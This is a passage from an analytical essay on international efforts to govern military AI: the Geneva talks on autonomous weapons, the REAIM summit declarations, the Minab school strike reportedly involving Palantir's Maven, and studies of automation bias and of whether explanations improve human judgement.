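How much was lost with the adjectives depends on whether the substitutes Utrecht proposed stayed in the text. Predictability fared best, since its substitute in paragraph 32 was a prohibition, which is stronger than an adjective in a list of risk measures. On the last evening, Türkiye listed that paragraph among the provisions still containing the word "must". Reliability fared worse, as France later listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, and legal reviews of modified weapons, among the matters missing from the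 report. Traceability probably lost most. To avoid interfering in states' internal affairs, the chair had shortened the paragraph where Utrecht wanted to add operational logs in the draft of 3 September. Without logs, investigators may be unable to establish whether the classifier, the crew or a faulty sensor caused a strike on a tractor.

Existing law may already require some of this knowledge. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for a member of the German parliament, addresses what current IHL requires of human control. Its criteria begin with information about the system and an understanding of it, followed by predictability. The paper has no separate heading for explainability either.

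The report creates no obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" restates only duties that a state already has, and that control and human judgement do not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", a fair question when a state has to record its own reading before it can accept the text.

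### A stricter position and a looser one

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would go further than the European governments. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It wants these rules in a treaty, and three days before the Group's final session it published a working paper on the elements of a legally binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

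France and the ICRC both use the word "sufficiently", but the ICRC's proposal would ban any weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently explain. In paragraph 40(c), explainability was one of several measures for reducing the risk of a weapon that states could otherwise use.

One reply is that IHL requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects, not to explain how the machine works. If a ship's gun has hit every test missile over empty sea, its use may well be lawful even if nobody can explain its classifier, and banning it would endanger the sailors it protects. This is a good argument against demanding the same explanation everywhere, but it is less convincing for weapons used over a town or a ploughed field, where test results alone are a poor guide. The ICRC's formula can accommodate both cases because it requires only a sufficient explanation of a weapon's effects. However, states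 would have to agree on what is sufficient, and they could not agree even on a list of risk measures.

Russia's delegate, by contrast, told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. Russia also believes these weapons have considerable humanitarian advantages. The delegate accepted that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

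Part of this is reasonable, because a crew controls a gun at sea differently from a munition over a town, and a treaty that prescribed a single method would suit one of them badly. But once Russia accepts that control matters for compliance, other states have an interest in knowing what Russia counts as control. Austria warned that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. The September debate provided some evidence for this warning. Ukraine regards legal reviews of new weapons as an emerging international standard, while Türkiye accepts them only as far as each state's existing obligations require. An instrument could require a result, such as commanders being able to foresee a weapon's effects where they use it, and let states choose the method. The second tier of the European proposal comes close to this.

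### The November mandate

The Group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that six days after his proposal, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained.

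Among the European governments, Austria wanted a negotiating mandate and a protocol, and argued that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. France told the preparatory meeting that the mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but that it recognised other views and would work towards a mandate that everyone could accept. The two countries therefore wanted much the same next step, and differed mainly in how readily they would settle for less. Germany had submitted a joint working paper with France, Belgium and Singapore, which, according to Panama's delegate, raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, the article on amendments and new protocols. The Netherlands had signed the two-tier paper in 2022, but its most visible role in 2026 was In den Bosch's as chair. He had warned in March that technology would overtake states if they waited, but he could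 hardly campaign for one side when he needed 128 parties to agree.

Supporters of a legally binding instrument had to settle for less. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed supporters equal in number to a large majority of the parties, but they could not override the opponents. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, described a watered-down agreement that leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

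The parties spent much of the last night on a few words. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that they settled on "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties will therefore elaborate an international instrument over the next two years. This may be a protocol, which binds the states that accept it, or a set of voluntary guidelines, which Russia and the United States would prefer. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reported that the conference left the Group to recommend which form the instrument should take. Since the Group also works by consensus, the states that blocked the word "negotiate" can block a recommendation for a treaty.

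Thöni expects the next round to work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states may use under regulation, as in the two-tier approach. Switzerland has asked that the elements dropped in September remain under consideration, so the four adjectives could return. France's list of unresolved issues covers reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, the details of testing, and how accountability should work in practice, but not explainability.

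## The REAIM summits and the wider use of military AI

The November mandate concerns autonomous weapons, but militaries use much of their AI to sort intercepted messages, compare satellite images or rank possible targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. The Netherlands began the REAIM summits so that governments could discuss these uses alongside autonomous weapons.

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) described the first summit as the result of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament. The motion called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva talks. But the Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022), an invitation to organise sessions at the summit, left concerns about LAWS to "the appropriate fora". The summit would cover the use of force and the steps leading to it,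 including surveillance, data analysis and command systems. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, likewise describes REAIM as a Dutch and South Korean effort to broaden the discussion beyond the Geneva talks.

Holding the summits outside the CCW had practical advantages. The CCW restricts weapons, so software that only recommends a target does not fit easily within it. A summit also does not need consensus, because each state chooses whether to endorse the text. Companies and researchers could take part too, and about 2,000 delegates came to The Hague. The DILEMA project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, by researchers on law and military AI, argues that debates on regulation must extend far beyond autonomous weapons. The French Committee had set decision support aside in 2021 and returned to it only in 2025.

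The Dutch invitation also raised two questions that later texts left open: what counts as a "sufficient understanding" of a system, and whether the risks of a system that is hard to explain are always hard to understand. The examples of the decision tree that mistakes bulldozers for tanks and the opaque gun with a long test record suggest that they are not.

### Three texts and their endorsers

The quotations below come from the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits' Call to Action (2023), Blueprint for Action (2024) and Pathways to Action (2026).

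| Text | Human responsibility | What personnel should understand | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | They "should sufficiently understand the characteristics of AI systems" | 57 on the Dutch list, including the United States and China |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" | They should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" | 61 at the close, including the United States but not China |
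| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms) bear legal and ethical responsibility" | Training should help them "understand systems' capabilities as well as limitations" | 35 on the day and 45 on Spain's later list, without the United States or China |

The Hague text calls for general knowledge of a system, including its limitations and any bias in its data. An intelligence officer could meet that standard without being able to say why the software had flagged a particular house. The Seoul Blueprint also covers particular outputs, which makes it the most demanding of the three texts on explainability. Its qualifier "adequately" leaves as much room for interpretation as the "sufficiently" that France later sought in Geneva. Its call for "trust" is also odd, because personnel need to be able to distrust an output when they have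 reason to, and the Blueprint has no matching word for that.

At A Coruña, the focus of explainability largely shifted from the person's understanding to the system's documentation. Under the summit's text, states should keep audit trails, records of a system's development and use, to strengthen "traceability, explainability and oversight". They should also consider risks around explainability and support research on making AI interpretable. An audit trail will help an investigator later, but it probably won't help an officer who has twenty seconds to decide. Seven months later, the Geneva text made a similar shift with the phrase "can be understood".

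In other respects the 2026 text is more useful than its predecessors. It extends training beyond operators to the chain of command, and includes a period of familiarisation before a system enters operational use. It also links each system to the uses for which engineers have tested it. An army that followed this would not use a classifier tested only on a muddy range to find tanks in ploughed fields. The Blueprint had listed decision support among the applications deserving particular attention, and the Pathways say that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

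France and Germany endorsed all three texts. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China in its official list of endorsing countries, although Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, mistakenly says China stayed out of both earlier declarations. China did decline the Seoul text, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

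The totals vary because states can join late. The South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61 for Seoul, while the Global Commission (GC REAIM) counted 63 a year later. Even so, support clearly fell in 2026. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania endorsed the Call to Action but do not appear in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

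Several people at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries move ahead. The head of China's delegation presented a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

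### The Global Commission and the General Assembly

In its 2025 report, the Global Commission (GC REAIM) treats understanding as a condition of responsibility. It argues that people who do not know enough about the facts and the likely consequences cannot weigh alternatives or justify an AI output for which they remain accountable. It therefore recommends audit trails covering a system's training data, settings, software patches and outputs, and the points at which a human intervened.

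They doubt that documents are enough. Civilian developers often publish a model card, a short summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Armed forces would have to adapt these cards to suit classified systems and account for enemies who try to deceive the software. Commanders would also need access to qualified people who can interpret the technical information and explain it under time pressure. This recommendation is demanding because it requires a specialist to be on duty when the output arrives.

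The report also describes ways to design systems so that operators can doubt their outputs. One is to supply "defeaters", which are signals or outside evidence that give an operator grounds to question or override an output. If software labels a lorry as a missile launcher, a defeater might be a warning that the image is three months old, or that a second sensor disagrees. An ordinary explanation would instead list the features that made the lorry look like a launcher. The commissioners combine these techniques with training against automation bias and against the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

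According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), the A Coruña text reflects two of the Commission's five core recommendations, one on law and ethics and one on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It leaves out the other three, which call for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent international dialogue and a central network of experts.

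Meanwhile, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. The Secretary-General then prepared a report, to which GC REAIM contributed its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. A second resolution, 80/58 of 2025, called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which the UN scheduled for June 2026. These resolutions do not bind states either, but the Assembly includes every UN member, even Russia, which the organisers in Seoul had not invited.

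### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, just over three weeks after the A Coruña summit. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

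Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the investigation can say with confidence what the software contributed.

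Whatever the findings, a rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven if a person approved each target, however briefly, because Maven was then not a LAWS in either the Geneva or the French sense. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel and staff may have prepared some targets long before, so this average is a poor guide to the time spent on each target. But it suggests why the quality of the human check matters as much as its existence. The duty to verify each target applied with or without AI. The REAIM texts also cover systems like Maven, and the United States had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which calls for personnel who can explain and trace outputs.

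If outdated intelligence was the cause, an explanation of the algorithm might not have helped. Suppose a program recommends a building because a database lists it as part of a military compound. That explanation is clear and accurate, but the building may have become a school since the last update. An officer would need to know the date of the record and have time to check it against a recent image.

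### Whether explanations improve judgement

The Seoul wording assumes that people who can explain an output will judge it better. Experiments give this only partial support.

Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had online workers judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Workers who saw the AI's advice were more accurate than either the workers or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The same effect in a targeting cell would make operators more confident in the AI's identifications, including mistaken ones.

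Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. An explanation that was easy to check led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

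The two results are compatible because an explanation helps if it makes an error easier to find, but may do harm if it only makes the advice sound well founded. A tired analyst can check little from a highlighted patch of pixels, but could quickly test the advice if given the image's date and a link to a newer image.

Neither experiment involved anything military. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) came closer in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some of them with advice from an AI or a human analyst. They tested the effect of people's background knowledge of AI, not of explanations. Those with the least knowledge were slightly averse to the AI's advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The study did not include any training, so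 this pattern cannot prove what a course would do, but it is a reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI makes soldiers more careful.

Professionals are also prone to automation bias. The Global Commission's report cites *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues, in which airline pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance did not significantly change it, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. All three REAIM texts affirm that humans are responsible, and the pilots' results suggest that such a statement alone will not make anyone more vigilant. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a good reason to keep logs as well as interview the crew after a strike.

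These findings do not apply directly to commanders. Online workers have no military training, do not answer to a superior and do not kill anyone if they are wrong. Commanders have staffs to question an output, but they also face fatigue, enemy deception and pressure to act before a target moves. The effects could therefore be much larger or smaller among commanders. The finding about the effort of checking seems the most likely to hold, because time is scarcer in combat than in a laboratory. Armed forces could test this by giving officers in an exercise some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many they accept.

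### What a voluntary text can change

A fair criticism of the summit texts is that they bind no one. They provide for no inspections or penalties, and the United States could endorse two and decline the next without breaking any obligation. The Blueprint also includes an assurance that work on responsible AI does not hamper military research and innovation. Brekelmans acknowledged the problem in Seoul when he asked how governments should deal with "the fact that not everyone is complying". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR replied in effect that stricter rules also carry a risk, since going "too fast, too soon" could drive many countries away.

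Defenders can point to ways a voluntary text might affect weapons. The A Coruña endorsers undertook to promote testing requirements in doctrine and procurement, and to consider accountability in tactics, rules of engagement and interface design. Procurement looks the most promising of these because contracts bind suppliers. Although the summit text does not bind ministries, a ministry that specifies audit logs in a contract can refuse a system delivered without them. The Global Commission similarly recommends that states use contracts to make companies show early on how they have reduced risks.

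The United Kingdom, which endorsed all three texts, is a documented European example of a state turning principles into internal rules. Its defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024, and the Commission cites the directive's sections on auditability and traceability as guidance on how to keep such records. The directive shows that a broad principle can reach the people who buy and test systems, but not that REAIM was the cause. The ministry had already published ethical principles for AI, including one on understanding, in June 2022, eight months before the summit in The Hague. Those principles may have influenced the summit texts as much as the summit texts influenced the directive.

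REAIM's influence is easier to see in diplomacy, where it led to the Commission and helped put military AI before the General Assembly. The fall in endorsements is ambiguous evidence of its influence elsewhere. If governments refused the 2026 text because it was more concrete, they must have expected it to have some effect, but disputes over other matters may partly explain the refusals. The summit in Spain ended with no host named for a fourth. RSIS suggests that any future meeting should focus less on another declaration and more on putting the existing ones into practice.
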